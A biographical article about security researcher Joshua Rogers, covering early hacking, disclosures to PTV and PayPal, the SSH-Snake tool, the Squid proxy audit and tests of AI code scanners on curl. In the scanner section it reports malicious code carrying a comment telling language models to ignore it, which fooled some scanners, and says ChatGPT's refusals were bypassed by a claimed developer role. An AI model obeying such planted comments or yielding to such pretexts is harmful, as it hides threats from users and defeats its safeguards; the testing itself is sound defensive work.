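# Joshua Rogers, security researcher: career, the Squid audit and the turn to AI code scanners

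## Early work: from game bugs to Opera's security team

Joshua Rogers is an Australian security researcher from Melbourne who lives in Poland and looks for security flaws in widely used open-source software. Rogers writes about the findings on a personal website, joshua.hu, and publishes code under the name MegaManSec. Two projects drew most of the attention. In 2021 Rogers audited Squid, a program that sits between users and the web and stores copies of pages, and found 55 vulnerabilities, 35 of which were still unfixed when Rogers published the list. In 2025 Rogers tested AI code scanners, which use a language model to find and judge flaws in source code. Rogers found more than 200 bugs this way in curl, a program for moving data across networks, according to Rogers's *LLM Feed for Hacker Joshua Rogers' blog* (2026). In 2026 Rogers reported further curl flaws for the security company AISLE.

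### Some terms

A bug is a mistake that makes a program do something its developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to cause harm, such as by reading private data or crashing a server. The person who reports a flaw and the maintainer, who runs the open-source project and decides what to fix, often disagree about whether it is a vulnerability or just a bug. Rogers (2026) reported four flaws in jsoup, a Java library that can strip dangerous code out of web pages, and published them as vulnerabilities. The maintainer did not accept any of them as vulnerabilities. Two of the attacks worked only if a developer had loosened the library's default settings, one needed an application that mislabelled its own output, and the last could exhaust a machine's memory, which the maintainer thought the application should prevent. The maintainer still fixed two of the four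 as ordinary bugs.

An accepted vulnerability usually gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A zero-day (Rogers writes "0day") is a vulnerability with no available fix. To convince a maintainer, a researcher normally attaches a proof of concept, a small input or program that triggers the flaw.

Static analysis looks for flaws in source code without running it. Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones make it fail. Many memory errors do not crash a program immediately, so researchers often compile in a sanitizer, which is code that reports memory errors and undefined behaviour (operations whose result the programming language does not define) as the program runs. In cJSON, a library for reading the JSON data format, Rogers found crashes that appeared only when two sanitizers were enabled together.

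Static analysis in particular tends to produce false positives, which are reports of flaws that don't exist. Someone then has to triage the reports, sorting real flaws from false ones and serious flaws from minor ones. Some companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, usually on condition that they say nothing in public until a fix is out.

### RuneScape, Teeworlds and a hacking forum

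This account of Rogers's start comes from their own recollection in *How I got into the security industry*, written years later. It begins with RuneScape, an online role-playing game Rogers took up at seven or eight. Players could sell the game's gold for real money, which attracted scammers. After falling for a scam, Rogers wanted to know how the tricks worked, and by about 2008 had joined forums where players discussed bugs in the game.

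The bugs were logic flaws. Players combined ordinary game mechanics in an order the developers had not foreseen, which could garble the picture, let a character die without losing anything, or create items from nothing. Other players showed Rogers one of the item-creating bugs; a few days later, the company banned Rogers's account and fixed the bug. Rogers's *About Me* describes an interest in how the games worked and how their procedures could produce unintended outcomes. None of this required programming. The first web code Rogers edited came from ready-made phishing pages, imitation login pages that collect passwords, that other forum members were selling.

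Rogers began programming properly with Teeworlds, an open-source multiplayer game written in C++ and partly in C. Around 2010 a German player helped Rogers install Linux, but answered most later requests for help by telling them to learn the language and read the manual. Rogers learned enough to build a modified game server, run several such servers on Linux and contribute code to the official project. Rogers also had to deal with people who attacked the public servers.

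In 2011, at 14, Rogers went back to RuneScape and found that old friends had started a forum for bug abuse, BugAbuse.Net, and had already lost control of it once. Attackers had used a zero-day in vBulletin, the commercial software the forum ran on, to break in and plant backdoors. The friends knew little about servers beyond how to upload files. Rogers took over the servers and became head administrator, with two other administrators and five moderators. The forum had 25,000 members, and nearly 5,000 of them logged in each week.

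Rogers learned from defending the forum. Members and rivals flooded the site with traffic to knock it offline and tried to talk their way into accounts. Somebody hijacked a moderator's account and deleted every post. The forum had no backups, but Rogers recovered the posts using an obscure database function. Rogers also found vulnerabilities in vBulletin and its add-ons and worked with the publishers on fixes, which is the earliest vulnerability reporting mentioned in either account.

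Members of the forum traded stolen databases and used them to take over players' accounts. Rogers also broke into websites, collected their databases, and sold access to a search engine that looked up people's leaked details, including passwords. In 2013 the head of the company behind RuneScape publicly blamed the forum's users for attacking players and stealing from them. Rogers learned SQL injection in these years. If a website builds database queries from text that visitors type and doesn't filter that text, a visitor can use SQL injection to insert their own commands.

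### Two disclosures in 2014

In 2014 the Australian and international technology press reported on a Melbourne teenager called Joshua Rogers. This is the same Rogers, who lists the posts on both cases as their own in *Revisiting My Old Blog*.

The first case concerned Public Transport Victoria (PTV), the agency that runs the state's transport system. Rogers, then 16, told ABC News that they were looking up Christmas and Boxing Day ticket prices when the site returned an error, and that they instinctively knew what it meant, according to International Business Times' *Schoolboy Joshua Rogers, 16, may face suit after exposing PTV online security*. The error pointed to an SQL injection flaw. CIO's *Australian police investigating teen who found database flaw* reported that the affected database held about 600,000 records with addresses, passwords, birth dates, phone numbers and partial credit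 card numbers. It is unclear how much of each card number was exposed. Rogers said that only three digits were missing, while IEEE Spectrum's *Australian Agency Calls Cops on Teenage Do-Gooder Who Reports Website Vulnerability* reported that nine of the sixteen digits were exposed.

On 26 December 2013, a public holiday, Rogers emailed 13 PTV employees, including the chief information officer, about a serious vulnerability they had found, saying they did not know whom to tell. Nobody answered. About two weeks later Rogers went to *The Age*, a Melbourne newspaper, but did not publish the flaw or any of the data. When the newspaper asked PTV for comment, PTV reported Rogers to the police, which a spokeswoman called a "matter of process". The agency said that Rogers had accessed the database illegally, that it no longer used the database, and that it had informed the state's privacy commissioner.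 Rogers said they had downloaded two or three records to check the flaw and then deleted them. Phil Kernick of the security consultancy CQR thought Rogers was probably not the first to find the flaw, in which case the data might already have been circulating.

Police searched Rogers's home in May 2014 and took a laptop, a server and a phone. In July, Rogers accepted a police caution, a signed acknowledgement of having broken the law, in place of a charge. "It's not like I could have said 'I didn't do it!'", Rogers told CIO in *Australian teen accepts police caution avoid hacking charge*. The article explains that firms such as Google and Facebook invite researchers to probe their sites and set terms for it, but without the owner's permission, even well-intentioned research can fall under computer crime law.

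PayPal did have a bounty programme, and the second case went differently. PayPal customers could choose two-factor authentication, in which a user enters a password and then a six-digit code sent by text message. On 5 June 2014 Rogers told the company about a way round it. eBay, which then owned PayPal, had a page for linking accounts on the two services. A user who logged in to PayPal through that page received a cookie, the data a site uses to recognise a logged-in browser, without having to enter the code. The user could then open PayPal's home page and get straight into the account. An attacker still needed the victim's passwords, but the code was supposed to protect accounts even when passwords had been stolen. Greenberg (2014), in *Australian finds way to bypass PayPal two-factor authentication*, quotes Rogers comparing the code to a second password that the flaw made "completely obsolete".

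After two months without a fix, Rogers published the details in August, forfeiting a reward that Rogers guessed was about US$3,000. "Money isn't everything in this world," Rogers said in Computerworld's *PayPal two factor authentication easily beaten researcher says*. PayPal first replied that the problem affected a small number of integrations and that it was working on it. According to Rogers, the company had said much the same in June. In a fuller statement, in ITPro's *PayPal's authentication is no challenge for one hacker*, PayPal stressed that nobody could get in without a username and password, pointed to its fraud detection, and apologised to affected customers. By Rogers's account, the fix arrived seven days after publication. PayPal may have been close to finishing it anyway, but the publicity very likely made a difference, given the timing.

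Other findings on the old blog from the same year included an SQL injection flaw in eBay's Australian site and a flaw in dpkg, the program that installs software on Debian and Ubuntu Linux. Dpkg is open source, the kind of code Rogers would later concentrate on. In another post, Rogers argued that a flaw in apt, a related program, posed no real risk despite its CVE number. Rogers also wrote a guide to hardening Ubuntu. In *Revisiting the past*, Rogers describes coming across a message on a security mailing list, almost ten years later, from somebody who still remembered the guide's advice to run Firefox under a separate user account.

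### University, bar work and Opera

Rogers then left security for about five years. The RuneScape hacking scene was fading, the forum was only breaking even, and Rogers shut it down when they started university. They took bachelor's degrees in applied mathematics and in cinema and film studies at Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne, and held a paid mathematics scholarship with the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute. Rogers also researched the history of video games in Australia, tracked down and interviewed people who had worked in the business in the 1980s and 1990s, and presented at two conferences with staff of the Australian Centre for the Moving Image. Rogers lived in Poland for part of this time, studying remotely and working in a hostel and in bars, first as a bartender and receptionist and later as a supervisor and manager.

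In late 2020 Rogers joined the security team of Opera Software, the browser maker. Rogers describes a broad job that included finding vulnerabilities in the company's systems and in the open-source and proprietary software it used, writing tools for the team, advising IT staff on system design, and running the bug bounty, which meant handling other people's reports. Rogers suspects that Opera had expected somebody who would run whichever tool had the best marketing and read out the results. Rogers also claims, immodestly, to have "hacked things that were claimed unhackable", and the account gives only Rogers's side.

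Some of the work is public, however. The MegaManSec GitHub profile links to a test suite, published under Opera's account, for the cryptographic functions of the programming language Pike. The suite checks them against Wycheproof, a collection of tests for known mistakes in cryptographic code. The profile also features LDAP Watchdog, which alerts administrators when somebody adds, changes or removes an entry in an organisation's central directory.

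Rogers left Opera at the beginning of 2024. Rogers writes that by then they and the company had given each other all they could, and that staying would have meant drawing a salary for problems already solved. They took a sabbatical to learn new technologies and work on their own projects.

### SSH-Snake

Rogers released his best-known tool of this period on 4 January 2024. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote server and run commands on it. Users can log in with a private key, which is a secret file, instead of a password. Administrators often leave these keys on servers so that one machine can log in to another. An attacker who breaks into the first machine can then use its key to log in to the second, which may contain a key to a third.

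SSH-Snake follows these chains automatically. According to Rogers's *SSH-Snake*, the program searches the machine where it starts for private keys and for the addresses of other machines that might accept them, then tries each key on each address. Wherever a login succeeds, it runs again from the new machine, skipping those it has already covered, until it finds no new keys or destinations. The output can be drawn as a graph, with machines as points and working logins as the lines between them. Rogers's announcement on the Full Disclosure mailing list, *SSH-Snake* (2024), gave the purpose as finding out how much of a network an intruder could take over from a given starting point. Rogers also wanted pictures of hacked systems, and told SC Media for *Attackers target Confluence flaws with SSH Snake pentesting tool*, "I consider myself an artist more than a hacker."

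Rogers called the script in many ways a worm, because it spreads itself from machine to machine. Criminals were using it within weeks. On 20 February 2024, Hernández's report *SSH-Snake*, for the cloud security company Sysdig, described a server where attackers kept the tool's output from about 100 victims, including login credentials and records of typed commands. The attackers had mostly got in through known flaws in Confluence, a program for sharing documents within a company, and then used SSH-Snake to move further into the victims' networks.

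In SecurityWeek's *Threat Actors Quick to Abuse ‘SSH-Snake’ Worm-Like Tool*, Rogers responded that the tool "simply automates what a human can already do", contains no exploits, and succeeds only on badly built networks. He said engineers should bear some responsibility for such networks, as they do for bridges and buildings, and that anyone worried about the tool should run it on their own systems and close the paths it finds.

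The advice is sound, but the first part of the reply is weaker than it looks. Rogers's own announcement had recommended the tool because the same mapping by hand would take a tremendous amount of time and effort, and the tool saves attackers that effort as much as it does administrators. Hernández also judged SSH-Snake more thorough than earlier worms of its type and harder to detect. Sysdig sells detection software, so it had some commercial interest in a frightening worm, but Hernández did not argue against publication. Hernández told SC Media that attackers will always have tools, and that a published one saves them some time but also lets defenders study and recognise it.

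By July 2024 Sysdig had named the group CRYSTALRAY and counted more than 1,500 victims. The attackers had by then added mass scanning, backdoors and several other open-source security tools, so the larger figure does not measure the harm done with SSH-Snake alone.

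## The Squid proxy audit and its long aftermath

In February 2021, a few months after joining Opera, Rogers began looking for vulnerabilities in open-source proxies. He found dozens in Squid, the best known of these proxies, and its developers were still working through his list more than three years later.

### What a caching proxy does

A forward proxy takes web requests from a group of users, fetches the pages for them and keeps copies, so the next person who wants the same page gets it faster. A reverse proxy sits in front of a website and answers visitors on the site's behalf. Squid can do both, and organisations also use it to monitor and filter traffic. The security company Calif describes it as common in schools and corporate networks. Squid's developers, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Dozens of Squid Proxy Vulnerabilities Remain Unpatched 2 Years After Disclosure*, say many people use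 it without knowing because some manufacturers build it into firewalls. Rogers put the number of Squid instances reachable from the internet at more than 2.5 million.

A user who crashes the proxy cuts off everyone who connects through it. The proxy also holds many people's requests in the same memory, so a flaw that leaks its contents to one user may expose what another was reading or sending. An attacker can exploit some of Squid's flaws by sending a malformed request as a user, and others by returning a malformed response from a website that a user visits.

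### How Rogers tested it

In *55 Vulnerabilities in Squid Caching Proxy and 35 0days*, Rogers lists three methods: fuzzing, static analysis and reading the code by hand. Rogers tested Squid 5.0.5 as a forward and a reverse proxy, over HTTP, HTTPS and older protocols such as FTP and Gopher, and examined its caching, its DNS lookups and the helper programs it starts. They also compiled Squid with different build settings, since some features are optional and a fuzzer can't reach code that isn't in the program.

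Rogers used a tool called AFL++ for fuzzing. It was poor at finding memory leaks, where a program reserves memory and never releases it, because a leak does not cause a crash until memory runs out. A sanitizer called LeakSanitizer detects leaks, but Pellé (2015) had pointed out in *leak detection with afl-fuzz?* that it did not abort the program when it found one, so AFL++'s predecessor missed the leak. Rogers added support for LeakSanitizer to AFL++, and AFL++'s *Notes for Asan* now documents the option.

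Rogers also ran fuzzers in parallel using network file systems, which let several machines read and write the same folders, so each can build on inputs that another has found. Android's *Tips for parallel fuzzing*, a copy of the fuzzer's own guide, advises against running fuzzers directly on such a file system because delays can leave them hanging. It suggests copying the files across with a script instead. Rogers mentions the set-up only in passing, as one of the new techniques they had some fun with.

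Rogers claims to have used "every conceivable possible user and build configuration", which can't be true of a program with so many settings, and the audit missed some flaws. In June 2026 researchers disclosed Squidbleed, a 29-year-old flaw that can leak other users' requests from Squid's memory. They had found it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to IANS Research's *Researchers Uncover ‘Squidbleed,’ 29-Year-Old Squid Proxy Flaw* (2026). An attack requires the proxy to contact an FTP server that the attacker controls, and Rogers had tested FTP among other protocols.

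### The 55 vulnerabilities

Rogers counted 55 vulnerabilities but published 45 pages about them. The numbers differ by ten because some pages describe several ways of reaching much the same flaw, each of which Rogers counted separately. Rogers also counted 26 bugs with no direct effect on security, but that figure is harder to reproduce. The list of bugs has 13 headings, one of which covers 18 cases of undefined behaviour, so counting each case separately gives 30.

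Going by the titles and the published explanations, the 45 pages divide up roughly as follows.

| Kind of flaw | Pages | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Failed assertion | 23 | Squid finds itself in a state its developers thought impossible and shuts down |
| Memory corruption or stray reads | 10 | Squid reads or writes outside the memory it reserved, or uses memory it has already given back |
| Memory leak | 4 | Squid's memory use grows until the machine runs out |
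| Missing value | 3 | Squid tries to read something that isn't there and crashes |
| Stack overflow | 2 | Functions keep calling one another until the space for tracking them runs out |
| Other crashes | 2 | Squid mishandles an FTP login or a response header |
| Cache poisoning | 1 | Squid stores a page that it cannot read back |

An assertion is a check that stops a program rather than let it continue in a bad state. One of the failures involves digest authentication, a way of logging in without sending the password. Squid checks that a user name is under 65,535 bytes and may then convert it to another text encoding, in which some characters take up more space. Rogers explains in *Assertion in Digest Authentication* that a name just under the limit can grow past it, and a later assertion then shuts Squid down. This is safer than overwriting memory, but it still causes an outage for everyone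 behind the proxy.

Memory corruption can be worse, because an attacker who controls what goes into memory can sometimes run their own code. In *Use-After-Free in TRACE Requests*, Rogers describes a request that asks Squid to echo back what it received. If the reply is larger than the administrator allows, Squid frees the memory holding the reply but keeps using it. The most serious flaw on the list was probably a buffer overflow, again in digest authentication. Squid maintainer Amos Jeffries (2023) rated its severity 9.9 out of 10 in *SQUID-2023:3 Denial of Service in HTTP Digest Authentication*. Jeffries wrote that a remote user could write up to 2 MB of arbitrary data into memory, and that this would crash the proxy on machines with advanced memory protections. SecurityWeek reported that some of the 55 flaws could let an attacker run code, but most of Rogers's demonstrations end in a crash.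 Opera's *Fuzzing HTTP Proxies* (2021), an early write-up of several Squid flaws, expresses doubt that one of the memory errors could be used to run code, adding "happy to be wrong!"

The practical harm of the cache poisoning flaw was that an affected page stayed unavailable until somebody cleared the cache. Squid handles the headers of a web response in blocks of 4,096 bytes, and it could not read back a saved response whose headers ran to more than one block. Later visitors got an error page with the whole response pasted into it, headers included. If an attacker managed to plant a script in those headers, a visitor's browser would run it, but Rogers called such attacks "completely theoretical" in *Cache Poisoning by Large Stored Response Headers (With Bonus XSS)*.

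### One flaw step by step

Squid's developers invented X-Forwarded-For, a header that proxies add to a request to record where it came from. Each proxy adds an address, so the header becomes a comma-separated list. If an administrator turns on the follow_x_forwarded_for option, Squid checks the addresses on the list against its access rules before letting the request through.

Squid checks the list of addresses from last to first. Rogers's *X-Forwarded-For Stack Overflow* explains that a function removes the last address, starts a rule check on it, and tells the checking code to call the same function again with the result. If the address is allowed and others remain, the function removes the next one and starts another check. The checks are correct, but each new call begins before the previous one has finished. A program tracks its unfinished calls on the stack, an area of memory with a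 limited size. Three addresses add only a few entries, but Squid set no limit on the number of addresses.

Rogers's proof of concept is an ordinary request for Google's home page, with a header that repeats a comma and the digit 1 five thousand times. Squid accepts each "1" as an address. The functions call each other once for every comma, until the stack overflows and Squid crashes. The attacker needs no password, but the proxy must have the option turned on. NVD's *CVE-2023-50269*, the official US record, traces the flaw to version 2.6. Version 6.6 fixed it by accepting no more than 64 addresses, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-50269*.

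### From private reports to publication

Rogers began reporting the flaws privately in March 2021. The Squid Project released a patch for one of them eight days after the report, according to its *SQUID-2021:2 Denial of Service in HTTP Response Processing* (2021), but others took much longer. The first patches for the problem with large stored headers came in April 2023, more than two years after the initial report. Jeffries (2023), in *SQUID-2023:2 Multiple issues in HTTP response caching*, credited both Rogers and The Measurement Factory, a company that works on Squid, with finding that problem independently.

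On 11 October 2023 Rogers published the whole list, with explanations and proofs of concept. In *Squid Caching Proxy Security Audit*, a message to the public mailing list oss-security, Rogers (2023) wrote that 35 of the 55 vulnerabilities remained unfixed, that most had no CVE, and that no patches or workarounds were available. Rogers added that they had waited two and a half years and that the project knew about the release. On their website, Rogers did not blame the developers, calling them helpful and supportive but "effectively understaffed". Rogers told readers that pressing the team with demands would achieve little, and invited them to send patches.

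If 35 flaws were open, 20 had been fixed, but only eight of the 45 headings in the message carried a tracking number, so readers could not easily tell which flaws were fixed. Jeffries replied in the same thread two days later with references for three more. Rogers accepted two and rejected the third because it belonged to a different assertion failure in the same Gopher code. As far as he knew, the flaw on the list was still open. Over the following week they added references for five more headings.

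Jeffries also answered a worried user on Squid's mailing list. In *2 year old security bugs not fixed?*, Jeffries (2023) said that the team was fixing the flaws in order of urgency, judged by how people commonly use Squid. Jeffries added that the situation was "(slightly) better than first appearances" because some fixes were missing from Rogers's list. Jeffries quoted Rogers's remark about understaffing without disputing it and asked for volunteers. The figure of 35 may therefore have been a little high at the time, but Jeffries did not claim that it was far off.

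### What the project fixed

The digest authentication overflow had been left unpatched since 22 March 2021. Jeffries's advisory dates the patch to 13 October 2023, two days after Rogers published. Alex Bason wrote the patch, which changed ten lines of code. The accompanying note, *Fix stack buffer overflow when parsing Digest Authorization* (Bason, 2023), links to Rogers's newly public page.

Companies that distribute Squid had a harder time. Andrea, a security engineer at the Linux company SUSE, reported in *CVE-2023-49288* that Rogers's proof of concept still crashed Squid with the setting that the project recommended against the TRACE flaw in older versions. Andrea wondered whether the advisory and Rogers's page described the same bug. On Launchpad, where Ubuntu Linux developers track bugs, one developer was unsure how the security team handled flaws that had no CVE.

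The project gave its full response a year after publication, on 9 October 2024, and apologised for the delay. Chemolli (2024), in *Squid Project Status with regard to "Joshua 55" vulnerabilities*, thanked Rogers for finding the bugs and sharing the details, but said that the "surprise publication caught us off guard". According to Francesco Chemolli, developers had been working on some of the flaws before then, and version 6.8 had dealt with the vast majority of the serious ones. Three groups remained:

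- A crash in digest authentication, which Squid leaves off by default. A login message that leaves out several related fields together gets past the early checks, and Squid crashes when it tries to measure the text of one of them. Chemolli expected a fix within days.
- All the flaws in pipelining, a speed optimisation that lets a client send several requests without waiting for answers. This is also off by default, and the developers expected to remove it.
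- Most of the flaws in ESI, a language for assembling a web page from separate pieces. Ten of Rogers's 45 pages concern it. An attack needs Squid to be working as a reverse proxy for a malicious server. The developers had left ESI out of the default build since version 6.10 and removed it altogether from version 7.

Deleting little-used code was sensible for a small team, but it did not help people who depended on those features or anyone still on version 5, which Chemolli said the project lacked the resources to support.

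### For and against publishing

Rogers's main argument was that most of the flaws were still unfixed after two and a half years of secrecy. People running Squid also could not judge whether it still suited them without knowing about the flaws. HD Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit, approved, and wrote that "The spirit of full-disclosure is alive and well" (Moore, 2023, *social @ 2023-10-11*). Full disclosure is the practice of publishing the details of flaws.

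Chemolli objected to the surprise, but neither Chemolli nor Jeffries argued that the flaws should have stayed secret. The objection is hard to reconcile with Rogers's statement that the project knew. Both could be true if the warning came late or reached only some of the team, but neither side gave a date. Publication also gave everyone working instructions for crashing Squid. When a user asked whether blocking TRACE requests would help, the Squid developer Rousskov (2024), in *Is a workaround for SQUID-2023:9 to disable TRACE requests?*, replied that it should stop a "script kiddie" blindly following Rogers's recipe, but that other requests could probably trigger the same or similar bugs.

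The overflow is the best evidence for Rogers's side. A severe flaw went unfixed for 31 months, and then a small patch appeared two days after the details were published. The release's claim that no workarounds existed was weaker. Administrators could avoid many of the flaws by turning off digest authentication, pipelining or the X-Forwarded-For option, or by building Squid without ESI, as the project later advised. If Rogers and the project had agreed on a date and published that advice alongside the list, users would have been safer, with little downside for anyone.

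The two sides also described the audit differently. Rogers called it independent in their message, while Chemolli wrote of "Joshua Rogers of Opera Software", as did the project's advisories from 2021 onwards. Opera had presented the proxy audits in 2021 as part of its effort to make the web safer. Rogers worked there both when the audit began and when they published the list, so the audit was independent of the Squid project but not of Rogers's employer.

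### The ICP flaws of 2026

Rogers returned to Squid in 2025 with ZeroPath's AI code scanner, which produced many of Rogers's curl findings. On 25 March 2026 the Squid project announced two vulnerabilities found through this work. Both were in its handling of the Internet Cache Protocol (ICP), which caches use to check whether other caches hold a copy of a page.

The first, CVE-2026-33526, is a use-after-free, like the TRACE flaw, and lets a remote attacker crash Squid reliably. In *SQUID-2026:1 Denial of Service in ICP Request handling (CVE-2026-33526)*, Jeffries (2026) credited the discovery to "Joshua Rogers with ZeroPath" and Asim Viladi Oglu Manizada, and the fix to Rogers with ZeroPath. The second, CVE-2026-33515, lets an attacker send an invalid ICP request and get back an error message containing small amounts of Squid's memory, which may include sensitive data. In *SQUID-2026:3 Out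 of Bounds Read in ICP message handling (CVE-2026-33515)*, Jeffries (2026) credited both the discovery and the fix to Rogers with ZeroPath and Alex Rousskov.

Both flaws affect only servers whose administrators have turned ICP on, but Squid's rules for refusing ICP queries do not block the attacks. Both go back to version 3, so they were already in the code that Rogers audited in 2021. Rogers did not list ICP among the components he tested.

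The project received the first reports on 7 September 2025 and more in January 2026, and had fixes in its main code by mid-February. That five-month wait was far shorter than for much of the 2021 list, and this time Rogers supplied code as well as reports. But the old disagreement over severity came up again. Jeffries described the use-after-free only as a way to crash Squid. Solar Designer (2026), in *SQUID-2026:1 Denial of Service in ICP Request handling (CVE-2026-33526)*, asked Jeffries to justify that or change the wording, because errors of this kind often also let an attacker run code or read memory.

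## Testing AI code scanners and reporting bugs to curl, 2025

Rogers found ZeroPath, the scanner behind the ICP findings, while looking for a product for an employer. According to Rogers's *Retrospective*, they had worked full-time at a cryptocurrency company since January 2025. Rogers told Bressers, host of the podcast Open Source Security, that the security staff there reviewed code themselves and hoped a product could take over some of the work.

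Rogers wanted a tool that could find vulnerabilities, malicious code or serious bugs from source code alone. Google searches were little help, returning blog posts, academic papers and older products with "AI" added to the name. He eventually found some candidates on Reddit, and a friend found others on Crunchbase, a database of companies. The first, Almanax, worked well on malicious JavaScript packages. A second was better, and the third, ZeroPath, was better still. Rogers published the results on 18 September 2025 in *Hacking with AI SASTs*.

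### How an AI code scanner works

Rogers acknowledged not knowing how the products worked internally. Rogers's three-step account of them draws on ZeroPath's published description, what the scanners displayed as they ran, and guesswork.

The scanner first indexes the code, breaking each file down into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the functions, variables and calls. Rogers guessed that it also turns the code into lists of numbers that make related passages easy to look up. Some products then try to work out what the program is for, because behaviour that is a flaw in one program can be intended in another. Fetching any address a user supplies is a vulnerability in a website, but it is the purpose of a proxy like Squid. Even so, one false positive Rogers got for Squid was a warning that users could reach outside addresses through it.

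Next, the scanner looks for suspicious places in the code, because a language model can't do much with several hundred thousand lines and an instruction to find the flaws. The scanner may trace paths from outside input to dangerous operations, run ordinary static analysis with very loose rules, or ask the model what could be wrong with each function in turn. The model then reads the other functions involved, tracks the variables and checks whether anything would block an attack.

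In the last step, the scanner removes duplicates and false positives, such as a flaw in code that never runs or one that an earlier check prevents. It also rates the severity of what remains. Rogers found these ratings close to useless. The scanner gave low ratings to some issues Rogers considered critical, but rated a read one byte past the end of a buffer as critical.

According to ZeroPath (2024), its scanner maps which functions call which, adds information such as where users must log in, and has a language model judge how likely a proposed attack is to succeed. It continues only with attacks rated above a set threshold. After Rogers's post, a ZeroPath co-founder writing as etlun said that the company used no traditional static analyzers and that AI had both found and triaged the issues. But the 2024 description includes a large set of fixed rules for known kinds of flaw, so the scanner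 may have more in common with older tools than etlun's comment suggests.

Rogers compared traditional static analysis to a spell-checker, which works from a list of known mistakes, and the new scanners to a grammar checker, which uses context.

### The trial

Rogers and a colleague first tested the scanners on deliberately vulnerable code covering 14 classes of weakness, including SQL injection. They added a collection of malicious JavaScript packages, malicious code with a comment instructing language models to ignore it, and malicious code hidden with invisible characters. They then scanned large open-source programs.

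| Scanner | Planted vulnerabilities found | Malicious code found | Large open-source programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath | Practically 100% | Some, though Rogers did not test for it | Hundreds of real vulnerabilities and bugs |
| Almanax | 85% | About 15% | Very few |
| Corgea | 80% | About 30% | Some major flaws, but about half of all findings were false |
| Gecko and Amplify | Almost none | None | Almost none |

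Rogers ranked Corgea above Almanax, although Corgea scored slightly lower, because it could find flaws that ran across several files. Almanax mostly could not, and it also missed an SQL injection in a ten-line program. The comment addressed to language models fooled Almanax and sometimes Corgea. ZeroPath often reported the same issue twice and misread macros, the shorthand that C programmers define for longer pieces of code.

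The most serious findings were in less closely watched code. In sudo, which lets Linux users run commands as an administrator, ZeroPath found several flaws in a feature that sends logs to another server. One let a server pass the identity check with a certificate for the wrong name, as long as that name pointed to the same address as the right one. Rogers also scanned some of Opera's open-source code and found a flaw that let an attacker run commands remotely. He and the rest of the company's security team had missed the flaw when they looked at that code.

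The percentages are rough. They come from one tester and a colleague, and Rogers did not publish the number of test cases or the number of runs behind each figure. The scanners give different results from run to run, so the gap between 80% and 85% could easily be chance, though the gap between ZeroPath and Gecko probably isn't. The figures for malicious code are the least reliable. In his slides for the KazHackStan conference, Rogers wrote that every product except Almanax failed to detect it, but the blog post gives Corgea twice Almanax's score.

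Rogers liked the variation between runs and used it. They would scan a program twice, then again with a custom rule for finding all serious bugs, including ordinary ones. Under this rule, the scanner also had to work out what the programmer had meant and report any code that did something else. Many of ZeroPath's critical findings came from this rule.

Rogers said nobody had paid them for the review and that none of the vendors knew they were writing it. They added that they would accept money or shares to use a company's product to find flaws in open-source software and to advertise that they had done so. This offer is a reason for some caution about their praise. But Rogers was blunt about the products that failed and listed many faults in the ones that didn't, and the curl developers later checked many of ZeroPath's findings themselves.

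### A loop that no scanner found

Measuring what a scanner misses in real code is hard because most old flaws have a CVE, and the scanner may simply look the flaw up. Rogers therefore tested with a flaw they had found by hand, which had no CVE at the time.

The flaw is in image-size, a JavaScript package that reads the dimensions of an image. It had 14.5 million downloads a week. Rogers's *Two infinite loop / DoS vulnerabilities in image-size* explains that they found it while auditing code for their employer's product. Some image formats store their data in a series of boxes, each of which states its own size. To get through the file, the package finds a box, reads it and works out where to look next:

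next position = start of the box + size of the box

If a box starts at byte 100 and has a size of 40, the package continues from byte 140. If the size is zero, the next position is byte 100 again, so the package reads the same box in an endless loop. Rogers's proof of concept is 68 bytes long. According to an advisory from the security company VulnCheck, which credits Rogers, the loop blocks the whole application, so a single uploaded image could take a website down.

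None of the scanners found the endless loop in the image-size code. Rogers then wrote a rule specifically about endless loops, with a definition and two examples, and the scanners still missed it. The examples may not have helped, because in both of them nothing inside the loop changes the value that decides when to stop. The image-size code sets a new position on every pass, so it looks fine, but the loop never ends if the size is zero.

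Rogers had reported the flaw in April 2025 and submitted a fix, without result. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-71329 only in June 2026. Snyk's *Infinite loop Affecting image-size package, versions* (2026) describes it as a way to bypass the fix for an earlier flaw and lists no safe version. The entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, also listed none in August 2026.

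### Why Rogers chose curl

Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads its development, was well known for complaining about AI slop, careless AI output that people pass on unchecked. Curl was receiving slop in the form of reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist. In May 2025 he announced an instant ban for anyone who sent one, in a post that Willison quotes in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*. In August he gave a keynote on the problem to a packed hall in Bonn, which he recounts in *AI slop attacks on the curl project* (Stenberg, 2025).

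Rogers told Bressers that it was natural to test software they used themselves. In the later retrospective they called it a "calculated decision", because curl had famously denounced AI-generated bug reports. Both explanations can be true, and curl was a good choice because few projects' approval would carry more weight. It was also a hard test. Stenberg writes in *A new breed of analyzers* that the project already ran five other code analysers as well as fuzzing, and fixed everything they reported.

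Rogers still hesitated. In Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?*, they said they could see the bugs in the code but worried about the tiny chance of being wrong and ending up in Stenberg's "hall of shame".

### From candidates to fixes

Rogers checked the first findings before sending them. When they could not follow the scanner's explanation, they gave the explanation and the source code to ChatGPT, asked whether the bug was real, and sometimes had it write a proof of concept. ChatGPT occasionally refused until Rogers said they were a developer who had received the report and needed to verify it. They also reworked the scanner's suggested patches before sending them.

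Rogers's first report reached curl in mid-September 2025. After about 15 reports, Stenberg asked where they were coming from, since they concerned unrelated parts of the program that nobody had touched in years. Rogers explained, and Stenberg asked for the complete, unchecked results so he could triage them himself.

The first list had more than 200 candidate issues. Stenberg and another developer, Stefan Eissing, worked through it in a couple of days, thinking it was the only one. Rogers then sent a second list of 47 and a third of 158. By 10 October the developers had made about 50 separate fixes from the first list and were still working through the other two lists. On 19 October Rogers put the total at around 150 fixes and attributed 98% of the bugs to ZeroPath's scanner. Two days later ZeroPath (2025) put it at nearly 170. The higher number is less certain, because the company's breakdown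 of 20 code changes submitted by Rogers and about 130 more patches made from the raw results adds up to only about 150.

According to Rogers, Stenberg said around 20% of the issues were false positives. If that rate held for the first list, about 40 of its entries were wrong and 50 led to fixes. Most of the rest would then have been real issues too minor to fix, or findings the developers disputed.

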